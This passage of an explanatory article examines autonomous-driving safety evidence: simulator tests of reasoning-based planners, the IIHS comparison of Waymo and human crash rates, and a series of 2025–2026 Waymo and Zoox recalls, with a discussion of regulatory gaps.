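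Seo and Joa varied how strongly the written reasoning in Alpamayo 1.5 affects the model's planned path. They tested the model in closed loop in Alpasim, a simulator built from recorded drives. A scene counted as passed if the car stayed on the road and caused no collision. The model passed 243 of 300 scenes without its reasoning, 252 with it, and 262 when a small controller adjusted the reasoning's influence at each planning step. At-fault collisions fell from 21 without reasoning to 13 with it and 7 with the controller.

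This suggests the reasoning helps, especially when the model does not follow it blindly. But each scene was driven only once, so a difference of nine or ten passes could be due to chance. Removing the reasoning from a model trained to use it also doesn't show how well the model would have driven if trained without it. On Waymo scenes, doubling the influence of the reasoning lowered the score from 8.236 to 7.973. Seo and Joa give an example in which the text calls for a lane change that the road does not allow, and the unadjusted model tries to make it.

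SimLingo also relied on shortcuts in the altered CARLA scenes, despite its use of language. When a group of pedestrians walked along the road ahead, it collided in 87% of drives, and its text often described a car or cyclist that did not exist. Orion, the other language-based system in that comparison, had the smallest relative drop in success, but it succeeded in only about half of the standard scenes.

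### From a failure to a crash rate

One altered scene is enough to prove that a planner has a fault. Predicting crashes also requires knowing how often the situation occurs and how often the car fails in it. The same is true of the dangerous drives that O'Kelly and colleagues searched for.

Neither collection supplies those numbers. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose their alterations to expose weaknesses, not to match how often such changes occur on real roads. Waymo's scenes are real, but its score weights 11 scenario types equally, however often they occur. The 0.03% figure covers all the types together and depends on what the search rules could find. A plan may also get a low rating just for being slow or hesitant. Even if a planner failed in exactly 10% of these scenes, its crash rate would be unknown, because the test leaves out the other 99.97% of the driving.

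## Robotaxi fleets in 2026: fewer crashes and repeated recalls

Unlike collections of rare scenes, robotaxi fleets provide a record of what goes wrong on real roads and, for Waymo at least, of how many miles the cars drove. In 2026, insurance researchers found that Waymo's driverless cars had about a third as many crashes per mile as human drivers. That year, Waymo also issued four recalls, each covering thousands of cars, because the cars mishandled floods, roadworks, closed lanes or police signals.

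Unlike the constrained policies in the simulator studies, a robotaxi combines learned networks with engineered rules, maps and remote staff who can help a stuck car. Nothing in the recall filings suggests that a cost budget or a Lagrange multiplier played any part. The fleets can show whether similar problems occur on real roads, but not whether they have the same causes.

### What the crash study compared

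The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, published its results in July. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts the reduction in crashes at 68%. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* gives roughly 65% for "last year", but the study's data end in December 2024.

The 68% refers to police-reportable crashes per mile in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) took the human drivers' crashes from state police databases and the Waymo crashes from reports that companies must send to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator. In the years studied, companies had to report even a scraped undercarriage, while human drivers leave about half of their crashes unreported.

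To make the records comparable, the researchers read each incident's description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. A crash that set off an airbag counted, but one in which somebody complained of pain and then left the scene did not. Of the 736 crashes across all companies on public roads with the automation engaged, 22% met this standard. Waymo's cars were in 89 of them, including 64 without a human supervisor.

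Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that time. Collision Repair Mag's *Autonomous Advancement* gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 203 crashes instead of 64, so the researchers would have to have wrongly dismissed about 139 crashes for the advantage to disappear. Chance matters more than such errors, because with so few crashes the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 76%, even if every judgement was right.

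The comparison may be slightly unfair to Waymo, because it counts Waymo crashes that a reasonable person would report, but only the human crashes that people actually reported. On the other hand, a company can keep its cars off the road in bad weather, while the human figures include people who drove through it.

The results also varied by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4% higher, based on a small sample. The overall figure is therefore a poor predictor of how Waymo will compare with human drivers in a new city.

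Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. Zhou and colleagues had blamed cautious driving for the rear-end collisions in California's 2018 figures. Waymo's cars may still hesitate too much, but they have fewer rear-end collisions than human drivers.

Injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The study's 50 million miles are too few to show whether deaths were also less frequent. Kalra and Paddock calculated that even a fleet with no deaths would need to drive 275 million miles to show a lower death rate. The study also gives no crash rate for Zoox or other competitors, because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

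### Six situations that led to recalls

A recall is a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect. Robotaxi companies own their cars, so they can usually fix the defect with a software update. Manufacturers write the recall filings, so the explanations of what went wrong are their own.

| Situation | Company and date of recall | Vehicles | Remedy | Did it happen again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
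| Stopped school bus | Waymo, December 2025 | 3,067 | New software | Yes |
| Flooded road | Waymo, May 2026 | 3,791 | Limits on where and when cars drive, with a final remedy to follow | Yes |
| Freeway construction zone | Waymo, decided June 2026, filing dated July | 3,871 | New software and operating changes | Yes, in a similar form |
| Heavy smoke | Zoox, July 2026 | 105 | New software | No repeat known when Zoox filed |
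| Closed freeway lane | Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | No freeway driving while Waymo works on a remedy | Too early to tell |
| Police hand signals | Waymo, November 2026 | 4,488 | New software | Too early to tell |

#### School buses

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the school-bus fault came from an August 2025 software release that changed how Waymo's cars predict what other road users will do. Waymo had already designed the cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could wrongly classify itself as blocking the bus and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

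NHTSA's *Investigation PE25013* describes a Waymo car that stopped, then drove around the front of a bus and past its extended stop arm, near students who were getting off. The company updated its cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The update did not end the problem. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) reports that Waymo tested its software on school buses in Austin that December. Another car passed a bus illegally on 12 January, and the school district's total reached 24. In November 2026, NHTSA began to review whether the remedy had worked, because most of the incidents had happened after it. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. That is encouraging,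 but those months include the summer holidays, and an illegal pass may not lead to a citation.

#### Construction zones and closed lanes

In April 2026, six Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. On 18 May, seven more cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. Waymo says in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) that the cars failed to recognise the construction zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or did both.

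Li, Kooij and Spaan had a similar problem with priorities in the SMARTS simulator, where a car learned to leave the road because the penalty for a collision was higher. Waymo does not say whether its cars learned their priorities or engineers programmed them.

The June update improved recognition of construction zones, gave them higher priority and made cars slow down when they might be in one. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June. However, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Another Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder when it tried to overtake a rolling roadblock, in which police cars weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back.

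California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety", and Waymo suspended freeway driving nationwide. Waymo filed separate recalls for the construction zones and the closed lanes, and the causes may differ, but the June update did not reliably keep the cars out of closed lanes. The first incident in the November recall came at least 14 weeks after freeway driving resumed, so a few months without an incident are weak evidence that a rare fault is gone.

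#### Flooded roads

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road in San Antonio. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway, so better detection alone would not have helped.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes only an interim remedy, in which Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when flooding was likely. A month later, two Waymo cars stopped in floodwater in Atlanta after a rainstorm, and the company paused service in six cities, according to Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*.

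Like the halt to freeway driving, these limits reduce risk by having the cars drive less. They are sensible while engineers work on a remedy, but they do not make the cars better at handling water, and they work only if the company can predict where the water will be.

#### Police hand signals

The hand-signal recall followed a crash on 8 May 2026 at an intersection where police were directing traffic. The most detailed account is *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet*, from the car news site AutoSpies. An officer signalled the Waymo to stop, and it did. Passing traffic then blocked its view of the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

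A human driver would normally remember the instruction and keep waiting. Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, six months after the crash, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. It filed the recall 13 days later, too soon to know whether the update works.

#### Heavy smoke

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, had a detection problem. On 20 June 2026, one of its empty cars drove into heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car braked hard while trying to steer away, then stopped. A remote worker guided it out.

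NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) records that Zoox updated all 105 cars on 15 July to improve how they detect and respond to smoke. The company had found no other such event. With so few cars, it may not see another for a long time, whether or not the update works.

### How both records can be true

A car that drives through a closed lane without hitting anything adds miles to the crash statistics but no crash, so the 11 closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 9 November 2026 had little effect on the average crash rate. In 2025, NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week. At that pace, the fleet would have driven about 11 million miles in that period. Human drivers would average about 46 police-reportable crashes over that distance, and Waymo would have about 15 at the rate in the IIHS study.

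None of the 11 incidents caused a collision. If all of them had, Waymo's total would have risen to about 26, still far below the human figure. But crashes in closed lanes could be much worse than average, because people may be working there on foot. A crash rate that counts every police-reportable crash once does not reflect that difference in severity.

The two records also cover different periods. The crash data end eight months before the software release that caused the school-bus fault. Waymo added freeway driving in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles only in 2025, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. The 68% figure therefore comes from earlier software that drove mostly on roads other than freeways. Newer crash data might well look just as good, but this study doesn't include them.

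Unlike human drivers, the cars also run the same software, so when one Waymo misreads a closure, the next may well do the same. Of the 13 incidents in the construction-zone recall, five happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. The incidents are therefore not independent, and treating them as if they were would make the estimated rate look more precise than it is.

Some harm never appears in crash statistics. The *Dallas Observer* describes a video of a Waymo blocking an ambulance near a mass shooting in Austin. Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA warned in July of a "clear pattern" of driverless cars interfering with police and other first responders. Sudden braking can also injure people without a collision. Engadget cites a TechCrunch investigation that found dozens of injuries among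 people testing Waymo and Zoox cars in 2025, most commonly from abrupt braking. The injured were employees in test vehicles, so the figures do not give an injury rate for passengers.

The recalls do not prove that robotaxis handle these situations worse than people do. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses and drive into floods, but their errors don't lead to recalls. A fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered and what share it passed. Before deciding on the recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the filing gives no figures.

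### What testing before release missed

The school-bus case shows how a test result can become out of date. Waymo's cars already had the feature that keeps them from blocking buses, but the fault appeared only after the company changed how the cars predict other road users' behaviour. A car that passed a school-bus test in July 2025 might have failed the same test in September. To catch such a fault, engineers have to repeat old tests with each new release, including tests of behaviour they did not mean to change.

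It is unclear from the filing whether Waymo ran such a test before the August release. According to the filing, Waymo validated the November update before installing it, but cars still passed school buses afterwards. The staged tests with real buses in Austin that December didn't prevent the January violation either, though they may have helped Waymo improve the software later.

In their recall filings on floods, construction zones and smoke, the companies do not say whether they had simulated those situations beforehand. If engineers had never simulated a car approaching deep water on a fast road, adding such scenes might fix the problem. If they had, and the simulated car stopped safely, they would need to find out why the real one did not. Recall filings would be more useful if companies stated which case applied.

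### Federal standards still in development

The United States has no federal performance standard for automated driving. In July 2026, NHTSA said it was speeding up work on the first ones, according to Streetsblog. Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke* reports that the agency aims to finish its standards for driving competence before President Trump's current term ends in January 2029. NHTSA has not yet settled what a car will have to do at a flooded road or a smoke-covered fire scene.

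For now, regulators mostly act after something has gone wrong, through recalls, investigations and restrictions such as California's freeway ban. A fault does not necessarily stop a company from operating. On 31 July, two weeks after the smoke recall, NHTSA (2026) exempted Zoox from some vehicle standards for two years.

A Streetsblog opinion piece proposes that manufacturers identify the conditions in which ordinary driving rules may conflict with emergency directions or temporary road layouts, then demonstrate what the car does in each, including when its software is uncertain. It would also limit what remote staff can authorise and require a record of their decisions. These requirements would cover the hand-signal crash and the construction zones quite well, but would help less with hazards that nobody thought to list. The school-bus fault would also require a rule that the car pass the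 tests again after every significant software change.

Better crash reporting would be easier to introduce. Companies must report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage. Teoh and colleagues had to read and classify each incident by hand, which they warn will become unworkable as fleets grow. Mandatory mileage reports would at least let researchers calculate crash rates for every company. To find out whether a remedy works, regulators would also need to know how often the cars meet stopped school buses, closed lanes and flooded roads, including the times they handle them correctly.
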